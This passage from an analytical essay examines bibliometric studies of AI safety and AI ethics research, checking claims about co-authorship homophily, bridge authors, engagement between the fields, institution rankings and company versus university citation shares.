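| Authors with one paper | 16,126 | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) |
| Authors with two or more | 4,564 | 1,233 (27.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |

Surprisingly, 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed, which Roytburg and Miller don't discuss. If researchers had no preference for either field, and each of their papers were a random draw from the corpus, 59 percent of authors with two papers would be mixed, and 81 percent of those with three. The real figure is lower, so researchers do tend to stay in one field. But it should be much lower still if the two communities hardly ever interacted.

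Not all of these authors have worked in both fields. A single mixed paper is enough for an author to be labeled mixed, and someone who never crossed over would have an 18 percent chance of getting that label with two papers and a 39 percent chance with five. Papers can also be mislabeled. If the abstract of a fairness paper mentions "testing", the paper and all its authors are labeled mixed. The number of people who do both kinds of research is therefore probably below 2,328, but every other result in the study relies on the same labels.

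### Whether 83.1 percent of collaborations stay in one field

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1 percent for the whole author network, 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. They take the overall figure to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work only on safety or only on ethics.

It looks odd at first that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. To see why, let SS be the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between a safety author and an ethics author. Then

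SS / (SS + SE) = 0.735 and EE / (EE + SE) = 0.682.

For every 100 SE links, there must be 277 SS links and 214 EE links. The share of all links that stay within a field is then

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831,

which is exactly the overall figure. An SE link counts against both fields in the separate figures but only once in the total, and this is why the total is higher.

The exact fit also shows that the total contains no other kind of link. If mixed authors had their own category, the total would also include their links to safety and ethics authors. The same calculation reproduces all ten overall homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report, for authors and for papers, to within 0.1 percentage points.

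Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors, who are half of the network, to either safety or ethics, presumably to the side with more of their keywords. Leaving them out would have produced a homophily of 100 percent, because a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author has only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. But the network does contain SE links. The 83.1 percent therefore includes many people who have published in both fields and lean towards one.

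The assortativity coefficient compares the share of links within a field, 83.1 percent, with the share expected if links formed at random. Safety authors hold 55 percent of the link ends and ethics authors 45 percent, so the expected share is 50.6 percent. The coefficient is (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66, which on its face indicates strong separation.

### What the null models hold fixed

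Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, each of which they ran 1,000 times.

Label shuffling keeps every link in place and randomly reassigns the safety and ethics labels. If homophily is higher in the real network than in almost all the shuffled versions, people with the same label are linked more often than expected by chance.

Degree-preserving rewiring keeps each author's number of co-authors (the author's degree) but changes who those co-authors are. The usual method is to take two links, say Ana–Ben and Cal–Dee, swap their ends to get Ana–Dee and Cal–Ben, and repeat this thousands of times. This breaks up the research groups.

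Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in both null models (p < 0.01). However, neither model accounts for the labels coming from the same papers that create the links. A joint paper counts towards both authors' labels, so co-authors will tend to have the same label even if they have no preference for colleagues in their own field.

Suppose two co-authors have three papers each, one of which they wrote together. A coin toss decides the field of each paper, and each author belongs to the field with more of their papers. If the joint paper is on safety, each author has a 3/4 chance of belonging to safety. The chance that both belong to the same field is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 percent. If they wrote two of the three papers together, it is 75 percent. Shuffling the authors' labels would give 50 percent in both cases, so the test would show significant homophily even if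 nobody had any preference.

A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels, recompute each author's label, and then measure homophily. Another option is to ignore two co-authors' joint papers when labelling them. With either method, there would probably still be separation in this corpus, but less than a coefficient of 0.66 suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network that largely avoids the problem. Its points are papers, and it links two papers if they share an author. A paper's label depends only on its own keywords, so sharing an author doesn't automatically make two labels more alike. Homophily in this network is 71.2 percent overall, 61.6 percent for ethics papers and 46.5 percent for safety papers. The assortativity coefficient comes to about 0.40, and more than half of the counted links from safety papers lead to ethics papers.

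Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a few authors who connect the two literatures. This is possible, because prolific authors add many links to a network of papers. Someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers creates 45 links, 25 of them between the fields. But the automatic similarity between co-authors would also make the author network look more divided than the paper network, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

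### How concentrated the bridges are

A path from a pure safety author to a pure ethics author always passes through a mixed author, since the two kinds of pure author never write together. The network has 2,328 mixed authors who could connect the two groups, but most of the shortest paths may use only a few of them.

Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by degree and calculated the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the top 1 percent (about 46 people) and the top 5 percent (about 228). They then removed the best-connected authors and recalculated the shares.

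| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled | Top 5%: rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

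With nobody removed, the top 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the paths between safety and ethics. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, which makes them meaningless, the figure is still 52.9 percent. The division between the fields therefore adds only about 5 percentage points, and less than 2 for the top 5 percent of authors. These differences are statistically significant but small.

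In the rewired network, where everyone's collaborators are chosen at random, a few authors still lie on 38.3 percent of the shortest paths because they have so many co-authors. The way real research groups cluster raises this to 52.9 percent. Newman found that a few people also lie on a large share of the shortest paths in other sciences, so this pattern is mostly typical of co-authorship networks.

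Ranking by degree also favours people on papers with long author lists. Roytburg and Miller weight links by the number of papers two authors share, without adjusting for the number of authors on each paper. One 50-author paper can therefore place its authors high in the ranking, and some of the 46 may be there because they joined one or two very large collaborations.

The study also doesn't show whether these 46 people work at companies, universities or nonprofits. Roytburg and Miller write of "institutional silos" and blame separate conferences, funding and departments, but they didn't analyse affiliations or funding. Their network may well reflect such divisions, but it contains no evidence about which institutions are on either side or which connect the two.

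The abstract has a mistake that makes the result sound more dramatic. It attributes more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of papers, but the figure in the results is for the top 5 percent of authors. Roytburg and Miller kept the mistake in the proceedings. Five percent of the papers would be 322 papers, whereas the top 5 percent of authors are prolific and may together have written a much larger share of the corpus.

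### What removing authors shows

After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1 percent falls to zero. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as extreme fragility and say that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models. In the blog post *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc makes the stronger claim that connectivity between the two communities drops to zero once the top 1 percent of bridge authors are removed.

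But the zero has a simpler explanation. The top 1 percent contains only about 46 people. Once the 100 best-connected authors have left the network, no path can pass through those 46 because they are no longer in it. The same happens in both null models. (By this count, the share should already be zero after 50 removals, when it is in fact 13.2 percent. Roytburg and Miller may have ranked the authors again as they removed them.)

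The figures for the top 5 percent are more useful, and they contradict the claim about the null models. After 200 removals, the share falls least in the real network, by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

These figures show what share of the remaining paths run through a certain group, not how connected the network is. The share can fall to zero while every safety author can still reach every ethics author by another route. Testing fragility would require counting how many safety–ethics pairs remain connected after each round of removals, and comparing that with the number still connected after removing as many authors at random. Roytburg and Miller don't report such a count.

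Their better evidence is that homophily rises from 83.1 to 85.8 percent when they remove the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7 percent when they remove the top 400. Removing those 400, who make up 9 percent of the authors, therefore cuts the share of links between the fields from 16.9 to 9.3 percent. This suggests that people with many co-authors account for a disproportionate share of the cross-field work.

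But part of the rise may come from how authors are labelled. In the coin-toss example, two co-authors with three papers each and one in common had a 62.5 percent chance of being on the same side. With nine papers each, the chance would be 54 percent, because one joint paper has less influence on either label. Authors with many co-authors usually have many papers, so removing these authors leaves people with fewer papers, whose labels agree more often by arithmetic alone.

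### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the pairs of authors connected within a given number of hops, where one hop is a step from an author to a co-author.

| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers emphasise the five-hop result, in which only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. They call this quantitative confirmation of the schism.

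At five hops, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author, and the difference is larger at seven hops. Two isolated communities would each be better connected internally than to the other, but here that is true only of safety. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered across many small groups, some of which are closer to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-field figure with the average of the two within-field figures, which hides this difference between the fields. Even so, the cross-field figure differs from that average by only 2.4 percentage points at five hops and 1.0 at seven, where the difference is no longer significant.

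The 21.5 percent benchmark is also questionable. Label shuffling gives every pair of authors the same chance of becoming a safety–ethics pair, so the expected figure is the share of all pairs that can reach each other. If the shuffle had included only the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, this share would be about 18.6 percent, the average of the three five-hop figures weighted by the number of pairs. For the same figures to average 21.5 percent, about 83 percent of the authors would have to be on the safety side, which is implausible because safety authors hold only 55 percent of the link ends.

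Roytburg and Miller most likely shuffled the labels among all 4,564 authors, including the mixed ones. Mixed authors tend to have more papers, since each extra paper is another chance to become mixed, and people with more papers are usually easier to reach. Shuffling therefore moves some of the safety and ethics labels to better-connected authors. On this reading, 2.9 of the 4.6 points between 16.9 and 21.5 percent come from the mixed authors' better connections, and only 1.7 from distance between the fields.

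They also used a measure of distance that counts people as closer the more papers they have written together. The average distances within and between fields were similar, but the distribution for safety–ethics pairs was shifted towards longer paths (p < 0.01). For example, 80 percent of safety–safety pairs were within a distance of 6.0, while the same share of safety–ethics pairs was reached only at a longer distance. These percentages must leave out pairs with no path between them, or they would be hard to reconcile with the 40.0 percent within seven hops. As in the other results, researchers in different fields tended to be slightly further apart than researchers in the same field.

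### Whether papers discuss the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the text of 3,555 papers from the two fields, which is another way to look for a division besides co-authorship. Some of the safety papers come from 35 research groups, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, so the study covers some of the company research that a conference corpus can miss.

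A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far the paper combines the two fields' concerns. Together, the two scores divide the papers into four groups.

| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Disengagement: 3,392 | Radical confrontation: 32 |
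| High integration | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers. The division looks much deeper here than in the co-authorship network, but the standard for engagement was strict. Under the model's instructions, working on the other field's topics doesn't count as engagement. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback, a common safety topic, gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses safety as a field. A passing citation raises the score only to 2.

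About 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mention the other field, so at least a fifth of all the papers mention it but still count as disengaged. The subject matter also overlaps somewhat. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they covered, 17 percent of the categories in disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28 percent of those in disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list.

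It is also unclear what percentage to expect. Most papers address a narrow technical problem and have no reason to discuss the positions of a neighbouring field. The figure might be just as high for two fields that nobody considers hostile to each other, such as computer vision and robotics.

The scores are reasonably reliable, but not reliable enough to measure the small groups' sizes precisely. A human check of 272 papers gave a kappa of 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. If the model misclassified just 2 percent of the papers it labeled disengaged, 68 more papers would belong in the other three groups, which together contain only 163. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research and which they call a natural candidate for bridging.

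The 95.4 percent figure does not confirm the 83.1 percent figure, because a paper can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a fairness researcher and an interpretability researcher write a paper on a method for finding bias inside a model, their paper links the two fields, but its engagement score is 1 if it never discusses the relationship between them. An essay by a single ethicist arguing that safety research distracts from present harms gets a high engagement score but adds no links. Of the 32 papers in radical confrontation, 26 came from the ethics side, and papers like these might make the fields less likely to work together.

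Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This would lower homophily almost automatically, since every accepted paper would add links between AI safety and AI ethics, but it might not lead anyone to take the other field's arguments more seriously. The co-authorship network could be used to check whether the 59 critical bridging papers came from people who had already published with researchers in the other field. If most did, that would be some evidence that working together and engaging with each other's arguments tend to occur together.

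## Institution rankings from large publication databases

Roytburg and Miller left affiliations out of their network, so it can't show which institutions produce the most research. Two other groups ranked institutions by counting articles in large publication databases, with very different results. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, ranks Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua at the top on its statistics page, *AI safety*. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, and found the University of Louisville tied with Oxford.

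| Observatory, 2019–2024 | Articles | Scopus, 1995 to June 2025 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | Louisville | 25 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | Oxford | 25 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | Carnegie Mellon | 17 |
| MIT | 452 | Berkeley | 16 |
| Stanford | 445 | J.B. Speed School (Louisville's engineering school) | 16 |
| Berkeley | 412 | Utrecht | 11 |
| Google | 363 | Stanford | 11 |
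| Georgia Tech | 358 | Imperial College London | 11 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | TNO (Dutch applied research organisation) | 11 |
| Microsoft | 326 | Cambridge | 11 |

Only Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford appear in both lists. Both groups use full counting, so the counting rule doesn't explain why the lists differ. The Observatory's ranking is the better guide to who publishes the most, although its errors are large enough to change the order at the top. The Scopus corpus is so small that a single productive author can make a university a leading institution.

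Neither ranking resembles the 200-paper canon, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers. In the Scopus corpus, Google and DeepMind are at the bottom of the top twenty with seven documents each, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't make the list. OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing from the Observatory's separate table of the ten most productive companies, where Google is first and the Chinese company Baidu is last with 76 articles. That table includes IBM (241 articles), Amazon (194) and the engineering company Bosch (93).

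### How the two groups chose their articles

Azmi and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and found 608 documents, including 15 conference reviews and an erratum. A phrase search misses safety research that uses other words and can include work on other subjects. One of the 20 most cited documents reviews methods of estimating the charge of aircraft batteries. Another presents a framework for explainable AI with the acronym SAFE-AI.

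The Emerging Technology Observatory used a trained classifier to identify AI safety articles, according to its *Documentation*. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to label a larger set automatically, and trained the classifier on those labels. The classifier searches a collection of over 280 million articles from several sources, including preprints.

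The classifier's definition of AI safety, set out in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*, is deliberately broad. It covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and testing AI systems in use. It normally excludes research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

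The two corpora therefore differ in content as well as size. For 2019 to 2024, the Scopus search found 445 documents, while the Observatory has about 56,000 articles, of which 11,829 (21 percent) have an American author. The Observatory can count a computer vision paper on unfamiliar images even if the paper never mentions safety. Its rules would probably exclude one of the most cited documents in the Scopus corpus, which is about the rhetoric of an AI race between countries. Azmi and colleagues mostly found people who describe their own subject as AI safety. This is a reasonable population to study, but it's a small part of the research that the Observatory counts.

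### How far to trust the Observatory's order

When the Observatory tested its classifier, 73.1 percent of the articles the classifier selected were relevant, and it found 79.8 percent of all the relevant articles. These errors partly cancel out in the total. If the same rates held throughout, about 41,000 of the 56,000 selected articles would be relevant, out of about 51,000 relevant articles overall.

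The errors may not cancel out for each institution. Carnegie Mellon leads Tsinghua by 58 articles, but if 70 percent of Carnegie Mellon's articles and 78 percent of Tsinghua's were relevant, Tsinghua would be slightly ahead, with 459 relevant articles to 452. The real error rate may also be higher than the test suggests. The test set drew partly on safety-related conferences and workshops, so relevant articles were probably more common in it than in AI research as a whole, where the Observatory estimates that they make up about 2 percent. A classifier usually makes more false selections when relevant articles are rare. People also find the task difficult. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75 percent of the time.

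The Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking has also changed between releases. *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, puts Google first.

| Years covered | Articles | Institutions at or near the top | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
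| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford (Tsinghua fifth) | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 21% | 12% |

This table is weak evidence that American institutions, and Google in particular, have lost ground. The last two releases share five of their six years, and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number of American articles. Instead, it fell from about 13,500 (30 percent of 45,000) to 11,829.

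A change in the underlying data most likely explains the fall. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory rebuilt the way it assigns authors to institutions and countries, which lowered some counts. The Observatory also dropped Web of Science, another commercial database, which removed about 7 percent of publications. A loss of 7 percent would still leave about 12,500 American articles, so corrected affiliations probably account for most of the fall. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the corrected data. Google's drop from first to seventh place probably has the same cause, and the newest ranking is the one to use.

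The top ten institutions produce a small part of the total, however they are ordered. Their counts add up to 4,424, so they took part in at most 8 percent of the articles, and fewer if they often wrote together. The share would be higher if articles without affiliation data were excluded. Among the most cited tenth of articles in each year, the ten leading institutions took part in up to 18 percent, and Google moves up to third place. Highly cited research is therefore more concentrated than research overall, though most of it still comes from outside the top ten.

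The leading institutions also vary by subject, so a field can have low concentration overall even when a few groups dominate each specialty. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 3* covers 18 clusters of research on trustworthy AI, containing almost 30,000 articles, and identifies the ten most active institutions in each. Over 100 different institutions fill the 180 places. EURECOM, a French engineering school, leads a cluster on privacy in speech data but is far outside the top ten overall.

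### How one author can make a leading institution

The most productive author in the Scopus corpus is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the risks of superintelligent AI. He and his university each have 25 documents. If he listed Louisville as his affiliation on all of his, he wrote or co-wrote every Louisville document in the corpus. Azmi and colleagues don't break down each institution's documents by author, so the match could be a coincidence.

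Something similar seems to have happened at Utrecht and TNO, which have 11 documents each. Nadisha-Marie Aliman also has 11, and Leon Kester has 10. Aliman wrote her doctoral thesis on AI safety at Utrecht in collaboration with TNO, according to her profile on the conference website Underline, *Nadisha-Marie Aliman*. Kester's page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, *Leon Kester*, lists 13 conference and journal papers since 2018, 11 of them with Aliman.

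If Aliman listed both institutions as affiliations, her 11 documents account for both totals. If she listed only Utrecht and Kester listed TNO, the pair account for all of Utrecht's documents and 10 of TNO's 11. I can't be certain which is correct, but in either case two people probably produced nearly all the documents that put these institutions in the top ten.

Aliman and Kester also wrote two of their papers with Yampolskiy, so the three together have about 35 different documents in the corpus. These documents are 6 percent of the total but probably account for four of the ten rows in the Scopus ranking, including the separate row for Louisville's engineering school.

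This can happen because so few documents separate the institutions. Seven documents in 30 years are enough for a place in the top twenty, and six authors have at least seven each, so any of them could put an employer on the list alone. Liverpool, for example, has nine documents, and so does each of two frequent co-authors, Huang X. and Zhao X., although equal totals alone don't show that these are the same documents. Chance also affects the rankings, since an institution that would produce nine documents on average could easily end up with seven or eleven, which would place it twentieth or tied for sixth.

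The tenth-place institution in the Observatory's ranking has 326 articles. A researcher with 25 articles would account for less than 8 percent of that total, so no individual could have a comparable effect.

A small corpus also makes a field look more concentrated. If the engineering school is counted as part of Louisville, the ten leading institutions in the Scopus corpus appear on up to 24 percent of its documents, three times the Observatory's figure.

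### Countries

National shares of output also differ between the two corpora. In the Observatory's newest data, the United States has 21 percent of the articles, China 12 percent, Germany 5 percent, and the United Kingdom and India 4 percent each. In the Scopus corpus, the United States has 37 percent, the United Kingdom 19 percent, Germany 9 percent and China 8 percent.

Missing affiliations lower all of the Observatory's shares, so comparing countries with one another is safer. For every 100 American articles, the Observatory has 57 Chinese and 21 British articles, while the Scopus corpus has 22 Chinese and 51 British. British researchers seem much more likely than Chinese researchers to call their work "AI safety".

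Even the Observatory's figure for China is probably too low, because it counts only English-language articles and its sources lack many journals published in China. The Chinese output it does count rose by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024.

Azmi and colleagues add the American, British and German shares and conclude that the three countries account for over 65 percent of the research. This counts a document twice if it has both American and British authors. Since they also find that these three countries have the strongest co-authorship links, the real share must be lower.

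### The Scopus co-authorship maps

Azmi and colleagues mapped co-authorship among authors and among countries, but not among institutions. Their study therefore shows how much Louisville and Oxford have each published, but not whether either connects other institutions.

The author map includes only people with at least two documents. This threshold does limited damage, because leaving out an author with a single document never disconnects the others. The country map requires at least three documents per country, which can remove real links between other countries, because a country with two documents may have worked with a different partner on each. This threshold also hides most of the countries whose isolation the study presents as a problem. Latin America as a whole has about 1 percent of the documents, or roughly six.

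Azmi and colleagues describe Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang as the central figures on the author map, with smaller groups around David Flynn, Shahar Avin and David Manheim. They don't mention Yampolskiy here, although he has far more documents than anyone else. This may be because he often writes alone, as he did for two of his three most cited works. They describe Europe as a bridge between other regions on the country map. They give no centrality scores for either map, so both descriptions rest on how the maps look.

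They also report that computer scientists worked with ethicists or legal scholars on fewer than 7 percent of the co-authored documents. This would be a useful measure of how isolated the technical researchers are, but they don't explain how they determined each author's discipline.

### Counting first authors

Unlike full counting, first-author counting credits each paper only to the first author's institution. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work. The method doesn't show who supervised or funded the research, and it is of little use where authors are listed alphabetically, but it helps distinguish institutions that lead many projects from those that mostly join projects led by others.

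Unlike the Observatory and Azmi and colleagues, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) ranked institutions this way. It covered 692 papers on bias in AI, a subject that overlaps with the Observatory's broad definition of safety. In general research on fairness, the largest of its five topics, Google had a larger share of all authors than Carnegie Mellon (18.6 percent against 11.1 percent) but a smaller share of first authors (9.6 percent against 15.8 percent).

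These percentages seem to be shares of authors at a selected group of leading institutions, not of all authors. The first-author figures for Google, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell (10.5 percent) match 11, 18 and 12 out of 114, but don't match any whole numbers out of 319, the number of papers on the topic. If 114 is the right total, Google researchers were first authors on only 11 of the 319 papers, or about 3 percent.

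Shrestha and colleagues infer that company laboratories take part in many collaborations while universities more often lead the research. That may be true, but large teams could produce the same numbers, because a paper with ten Google authors counts ten times in the all-author count. Suppose Google and a university each write ten papers without outside collaborators, with eight authors on each Google paper and four on each university paper. Google then has 67 percent of all authors but 50 percent of first authors, even though it has never joined a project led by another institution.

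*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, uses a language model to judge which organisation led each of about 2,300 safety papers, so that a paper by academics with one DeepMind co-author doesn't count as a DeepMind paper. By this measure, the fellowship programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

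MATS ranks where it does partly because fellowships are credited as hosts even if they appear only in a paper's acknowledgements. The ranking also covers only organisations on a list of safety groups and funders, so it doesn't show how they compare with universities in general. Only about 600 of the papers have a confirmed connection to an organisation on the list, which suggests that roughly three quarters of this research comes from people outside the organisations most associated with AI safety.

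A first-author version of the Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking would be more informative and should be possible to produce. The Observatory publishes its classifier's labels for articles in OpenAlex, an open database that Shrestha and colleagues used for their affiliation data.

### Why the Gini coefficients are hard to compare

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how unequally the work is divided among institutions. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.5885 for all authors and 0.3867 for first authors, and concluded that leadership is more widely distributed than participation.

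But the first figure covers 703 institutions and the second only 369, because the second leaves out the 334 that had authors on some papers but no first authors. Leaving them out can change the Gini coefficient a lot. If two institutions have first authors on two papers each and two others have none, the coefficient is 0 for the first two and 0.5 for all four.

Adding institutions with zero papers changes the coefficient in a simple way. If *m* institutions have a coefficient of *G*, and the full set contains *M* institutions, the new coefficient is

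G′ = (M − m)/M + (m/M) × G.

With Shrestha and colleagues' figures, this is 334/703 + (369/703) × 0.3867, or about 0.68. First authorship is therefore more unequal than authorship in general across the same 703 institutions, contrary to their conclusion.

Part of this inequality is unavoidable. There are only 692 papers, so even an equal division would leave some of the 703 institutions without a first author. If each paper's first author came from an institution chosen at random, the coefficient would be about 0.53. Assigning the 2,502 authors to institutions at random would give only about 0.29, because most institutions would have several. These baselines differ too much for the observed figures of 0.68 and 0.59 to show whether leadership or participation is more concentrated.

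## Company publications compared with university publications

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from both database rankings. One likely reason is that databases omit papers that companies publish only on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added the research from those two companies' websites to a database search, then compared five companies with six American universities.

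In a study by Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind also publishes more papers than any of the universities. The researchers conclude that AI governance research, as they call it, is highly concentrated in a handful of companies. The lead in citations is probably real, but the study can't measure concentration across the field because it covers only eleven institutions, which the researchers chose in advance. Companies also leave some of their research unpublished, so the number of papers they publish is a poor guide to how much research they do.

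### How Strauss and colleagues counted

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contain terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". The material from the websites brought the total to 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

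Strauss and colleagues found the safety papers in two stages. A search for 23 keywords, including "alignment", "oversight", "testing" and "control", cut the number of papers by about half. A language model from OpenAI then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. A language model also sorted these papers into eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability, and ethics and bias, using only their titles and abstracts. They don't report any human check of these decisions, and they name three different models in different parts of the paper.

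Their definition of safety is broad. The testing category includes benchmarks of ordinary performance, and the alignment category includes work that makes models more helpful to users. Anyone who trains a chatbot has a reason to cite such work, whether or not they care about safety. Since alignment and testing account for most of the companies' lead in citations, some of that lead may reflect how useful the research is for building products.

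Strauss and colleagues count papers fractionally and divide each paper's citations in the same way. Each author counts for only one institution, and the eleven institutions in the study take priority over any others. A researcher who lists both Stanford and a nonprofit therefore counts entirely for Stanford, which shifts some credit from nonprofits to the eleven institutions.

### Papers and citations

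Strauss and colleagues tabulate each institution's citations only for generative AI research as a whole, so the figures below are not specific to safety. They still show how different the same institutions look by the two measures.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
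| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

The companies have 30 percent of the papers and 60 percent of the citations. Much of both comes from Google DeepMind, a label that here covers all of Google. Without it, the other four companies have 13 percent of the remaining papers and 39 percent of the citations to them, so their share of citations is still larger than their share of papers but is no longer a majority.

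The companies' share of papers is a little higher for safety research. After fractional counting, they have 255 papers and the universities have 438, so the companies' share is 37 percent.

It would be natural to conclude that citations are more concentrated than papers. Whether they are depends on the measure.

| Measure, across the eleven institutions | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share | 30% | 60% |
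| Largest institution's share | 19% | 35% |
| Three largest institutions' share | 52% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The Herfindahl index is higher for citations than for papers because Google DeepMind has more than a third of all citations. But the Gini coefficient is slightly lower, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are far below the other institutions in papers and among them in citations. The share of the top three hardly changes. The companies' large share of citations therefore mainly reflects which institutions lead, rather than a much more uneven division of the total.

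Citations also depend heavily on a few papers, so a single paper can determine whether a company holds a leading position. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for topic, a company paper has about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most cited 1 percent. Their totals omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, as many as all 433 of the University of Washington's papers combined.

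The same pattern appears even in areas that Strauss and colleagues say companies neglect. They searched for papers on eight subjects related to real-world uses of AI, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. The universities have 220 papers and the companies only 70 (counting a paper once for each subject it covers), but the companies have slightly more citations, 5,267 against 5,028. In medicine, nine company papers have 1,239 citations, while 53 university papers have 880. If paper counts measure attention, companies do neglect medicine, but readers who follow citations will mostly find company research.

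Neither measure shows how much an institution contributes to making AI safe. A long paper that takes two years counts the same as a short one, and researchers often cite a company's paper because they ran an experiment on the company's model. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citations don't account for originality, since universities often establish ideas that companies then apply and refine.

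### What eleven institutions can show

The study supports a comparison between these companies and these universities, but it can't show what share of safety research the companies produce, because most of the field is outside the sample. The sample includes no nonprofits, fellowship programmes or universities outside the United States, so it omits Oxford and Tsinghua, which is second in the Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking.

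If all other institutions together produced 2,000 safety papers on generative AI in these years (an invented number), the five companies' share of papers would fall from 37 percent to 9 percent. Their share of citations would fall too, though probably by less. Without the missing papers, Strauss and colleagues can't tell whether the companies are dominant or only ahead of some well-known universities.

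The researchers also count research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as papers, but not similar posts by university groups. They leave out product announcements, technical descriptions of released models, and posts that repeat a paper. They treat everything these two companies publish as generative AI research, while a university paper must contain one of the search terms. These rules favour Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the finding that they don't publish more safety papers than the leading universities more convincing.

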